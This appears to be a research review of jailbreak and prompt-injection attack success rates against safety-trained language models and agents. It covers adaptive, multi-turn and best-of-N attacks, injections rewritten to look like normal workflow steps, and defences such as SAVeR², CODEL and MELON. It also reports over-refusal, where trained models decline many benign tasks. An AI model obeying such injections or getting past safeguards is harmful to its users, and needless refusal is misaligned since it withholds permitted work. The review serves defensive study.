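In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers attack assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, some of which Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning on a preference model's score. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The preference model also scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the lowest score in each conversation. By that score, the models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, but the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

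Neither measure is fully reliable. The preference model that scored the conversations had also supplied the reward, so its scores may be too high for the models trained on them. The ratings depend on who gives them. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, their agreement with each other and with the original attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

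The assistant that was hardest to attack was not trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 replies to each message, and the worker saw only the two that the preference model rated least harmful. However, its replies tended to be evasive, and the largest model trained with reinforcement learning did just as well by the minimum score.

Other assistants had only a prompt with examples of good behaviour. The crowdworkers found them no harder to attack than plain ones, although Anthropic's earlier tests on fixed prompts had suggested that such examples made models much less toxic.

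### Why one model has many attack success rates

An attacker who reads the model's replies can learn where a defence fails and revise the next attempt, but a prompt from a fixed set never adjusts to the defence, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two defences that rely on how the developer arranges an agent's prompt. Attacks from a fixed benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Neither defence uses reinforcement learning, but results such as Qwen3-4B's also come from fixed prompts, so they may understate how often adaptive attacks would succeed.

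A multi-turn attack lets the attacker adapt within a single attempt. After Self-RedTeam's training, for instance, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of requests against the 7-billion-parameter model, while a multi-turn attack succeeded on 80%.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

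```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how large the effect can be in practice. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary randomness setting, a Qwen3 grader found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. (A keyword check that looked only for the absence of refusal phrases reported 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text.)

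The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Real requests differ, and the same single-attempt rate can then lead to very different results:

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt per request | 100 attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 63% |
| 10% on a tenth of requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 10% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% |

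*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution to model how the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. For example, if the distribution's parameters are 0.1 and 9.9, the average chance is 1%, but most requests almost never succeed. An attacker who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times then has a 22% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts raise that to 37%. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can switch to a new random request each time, which gives a 63% chance over 100 attempts.

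Results for a single request don't extrapolate to a whole test set. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the chance that every attempt on one request fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many requests, that chance can shrink much more slowly, because a few very resistant requests dominate the average.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how dependable an attack is by counting a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts, but it succeeds in all ten only 35% of the time. A developer worried about a single leak of dangerous information needs to know the chance of at least one success.

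The number of attempts each attack gets also affects which one looks strongest. On the Vicuna model, Nguyen and colleagues first found a success rate of 64% for a rewriting attack and 32% for an attack based on fictional scenarios. When they gave the fictional attack five responses instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, the fictional attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

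### Jailbreaks against reasoning models

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has some of the lowest attack success rates reported for reasoning models. It compares its method with TARS, the GRPO method of Kim and colleagues, and with RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1, which both use supervised training on written reasoning. Averaged over three attacks, the defense success rate was 97.3% for SAVeR², 92.7% for TARS, 93.7% for RealSafe-R1 and 86.7% for STAR-1. The table shows the same results as attack success rates. Its last column gives the possible range for an attacker who can try all three attacks on each request, assuming that all three were tested on the same requests.

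| Method | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Average | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 16% | 16% | 8% | 13.3% | 16–40% |
| TARS | 16% | 4% | 2% | 7.3% | 16–22% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 11% | 6% | 2% | 6.3% | 11–19% |
| SAVeR² | 4% | 2% | 2% | 2.7% | 4–8% |

Most of SAVeR²'s lead over TARS and RealSafe-R1 comes from GCG, which searches for strings of characters. The three do equally well against TAP. The average success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the method, since the most effective attack on TARS succeeds more than twice as often as the average.

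SAVeR² trains with GRPO on the sum of four scores. The first is for reasoning that identifies the risk in the request, the second for reasoning and answers that contain nothing harmful, the third for answers that follow from the reasoning, and the fourth for constructive advice alongside a refusal. GPT-4o gives the scores using notes that another model wrote for each prompt, such as which risks to look for.

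Removing the harmlessness score raised attack success the most. On WildJailbreak, attack success against the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.6% to 33.6% without that score, to 10.4% without the risk-identification score, and to 6.8% without the consistency score.

Ordinary GRPO with a single safety score was enough to make the final answers safe, bringing WildJailbreak attack success down to 0.8% on the same model. Using four scores, as SAVeR² does, mainly improved the reasoning. On a benchmark that examines the reasoning separately, SAVeR² passed 77.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for ordinary GRPO and 24.6% for the untrained model.

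The grader, GPT-4o, agreed with human annotators on 90% to 94% of judgements about responses held out from training, depending on the score. The notes reduced its average error from 0.158 to 0.101. Sun and colleagues also compared human labels with those of Llama Guard, which scored much of the final evaluation. The two sets of labels agreed on 99% of SAVeR²'s outputs, but every human label in that sample was "safe", so the comparison can't show whether Llama Guard would have detected a harmful answer from the trained model.

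The low attack success rates came with much more over-refusal. The 7-billion-parameter model's main safety scores match those of a version that wrongly refused 47.7% of benign prompts, averaged over three test sets, compared with 4.7% for the untrained model. Adding rewards for answering benign prompts cut this to 22.3% but raised WildJailbreak attack success from 1.6% to 4.4%. If the version without these rewards also produced the 97.3% average, that result came with the same 47.7% over-refusal rate.

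In Kim and colleagues' tests of TARS, the benefit of reinforcement learning depended heavily on the attack. TARS had a large advantage over supervised training under PAIR but a much smaller one under GCG, where attack success works out to about 10% for TARS and 18% for supervised training. GCG targeted the start of the reasoning and often disrupted it, so only 69% of the TARS model's responses finished their reasoning in the right format.

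The model that Kim and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning but without any reasoning was safer than the supervised reasoning model under PAIR and less safe under GCG. All these tests used single-turn attacks.

### Hidden instructions against agents

An agent that reads web pages or emails can encounter a prompt injection even when its user asks for nothing harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the injected instruction. Refusing everything is a poor defence because the user's own task is usually legitimate.

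*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of an agent's work for both safety and progress. Rejecting an injected instruction earns 2 points, an unclear response loses 0.5 and obeying the attacker loses 8. Advancing the user's task earns another 1.2 points, while wasting the step loses 2.5. A step that rejects the injection but wastes the step therefore totals −0.5, compared with 3.2 for one that rejects it and advances the task. Badly formatted output also incurs a small penalty.

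The 8-point penalty has less effect than it seems to, because training standardises the safety and progress scores separately within each group of responses. If a group contains only 2s and −8s, the safety advantages are the same as for 1s and 0s. The size of the penalty matters only when the group also contains unclear responses.

The method combines supervised training, reinforcement learning and a search for new attacks against the current agent. Yang and colleagues removed parts of it in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B and AgentDojo, a test of agents in settings such as banking and travel:

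| Training | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 43.2% |
| Supervised only | 14.4% | 41.9% |
| Full method without the safety reward | 23.7% | 40.7% |
| Full method without the progress reward | 11.9% | 49.2% |
| Full method with fixed attacks | 9.7% | 76.2% |
| Full method | 4.2% | 83.1% |

Removing the safety reward raised attack success from 4.2% to 23.7%, which is higher than after supervised training alone. If that version started from the same supervised model, rewarding only progress undid some of the safety it had learned. However, the progress reward improved safety as well as usefulness.

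Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against the finished agent. In two test suites built on AgentDojo, injections adjusted to the defence succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent easier to attack. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare every pair of four attempts at a task and rewards each attempt mainly for its number of wins. This method lowered attack success for three of four open-weight models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 55% to 42% for injections in the user's prompt and from 40% to 33% for those hidden in what the agent reads. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the first rate rose from 19% to 28% and the second from 28% to 39%.

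In a separate test, Phi-4 refused 43% of benign tasks before training and 19% after. The judge chose the safer and more appropriate attempt, so it could penalise needless refusals, but the model lost some protection along with those refusals.

The smaller changes may be partly noise. In six repeats of the Qwen2.5-7B run, the attack success rate for injections in the user's prompt averaged 42%, plus or minus 11 points.

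### Defences that use no reward

Yang and colleagues ran several other defences on the same AgentDojo attacks. MELON reruns each step with the user's instruction hidden and checks whether the agent still takes the same action, which would suggest that an injection is in control. PromptArmor has another model filter out injections, and PIGuard is a trained detector. Meta-SecAlign trains the agent itself, using pairs of better and worse responses instead of a reward. The table gives attack success first and then the share of user tasks completed under attack:

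| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% / 43.2% | 18.9% / 67.9% |
| PromptArmor | 31.4% / 28.8% | 8.5% / 17.8% |
| PIGuard | 17.0% / 32.2% | 22.9% / 3.4% |
| MELON | 8.5% / 17.0% | 1.7% / 18.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.8% / 60.2% | 2.5% / 61.0% |
| CODEL | 4.2% / 83.1% | 5.1% / 79.7% |

On Llama, MELON and Meta-SecAlign block more attacks than CODEL does. The advantage of reinforcement learning on both models is higher task completion. CODEL's agent finishes about 80% of its users' tasks under attack, and none of the others finishes more than 61%.

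Low attack success rates on fixed injections can also rise when the attacks are rewritten. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks, keeping the attacker's goal but making the harmful step look like part of a normal workflow and come several steps later. Success rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign and from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard. On the two adaptive suites, attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 18.9% and 17.5% of the time, so CODEL's advantage was larger on one suite than on the other.

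For jailbreaks, the closest comparison is between TARS and circuit breakers, which train a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal activity. Averaged over four attacks, Kim and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model balanced safety and compliance slightly better than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with circuit breakers. A Mistral model with circuit breakers often produced gibberish when given harmless prompts. Because the base models differ, the comparison shows that a small model can compete after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

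Another approach leaves the weights alone. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, describe a region of safe internal activity with a set of linear limits:

```
φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k     for every limit k
```

Here f is a list of features computed from the model's activity, and φ_k and ξ_k are numbers learned from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If the activity breaks a limit while the model is writing, the program changes the activity just enough to bring it back within the limit.

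This defence cut average success across nine attacks from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The first two reductions are as large as many from reinforcement learning, but the system had learned from examples of the three most effective attacks on each model. The comparison also did not include a defence based on reinforcement learning. Ministral's output under attack was sometimes incoherent, so a failed attack did not always mean a sensible refusal.

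On Llama 2, steering with an ordinary neural network was a weaker defence than steering with the linear limits, even though the network classified more test examples correctly (97%, compared with 91%).

### Deployed models

Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also tested two OpenAI models as agents. They could not retrain these models, so they added instructions for an optional safety check and a tool for refusing a task:

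| Model and type of injection | Attack success without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in the user's prompt | 76% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, in what the agent reads | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-5, in the user's prompt | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5, in what the agent reads | 3% | 2% |

GPT-5 was already highly resistant to instructions hidden in what it read, but much less resistant to instructions in the user's prompt. A single attack success rate for "prompt injection" would hide that difference. The additions required no training and helped GPT-4o far more than GPT-5, but they raised refusals on a separate set of benign tasks from zero to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

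With the same additions, the open-weight models that Agarwal and colleagues had trained still did worse than GPT-5 against hidden instructions, which succeeded against them 18% to 43% of the time. We can't tell from these results how much of GPT-5's resistance comes from reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training.

Sun and colleagues tested other commercial models for safe reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet gave safe final answers 99.0% of the time, but its reasoning passed only 48.9% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 95.4% and 40.5%. The largest SAVeR² model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters, scored 98.8% and 73.0%, up from 94.6% and 38.0% before training. Claude and the SAVeR² model would seem almost equally safe if only their final answers were tested.
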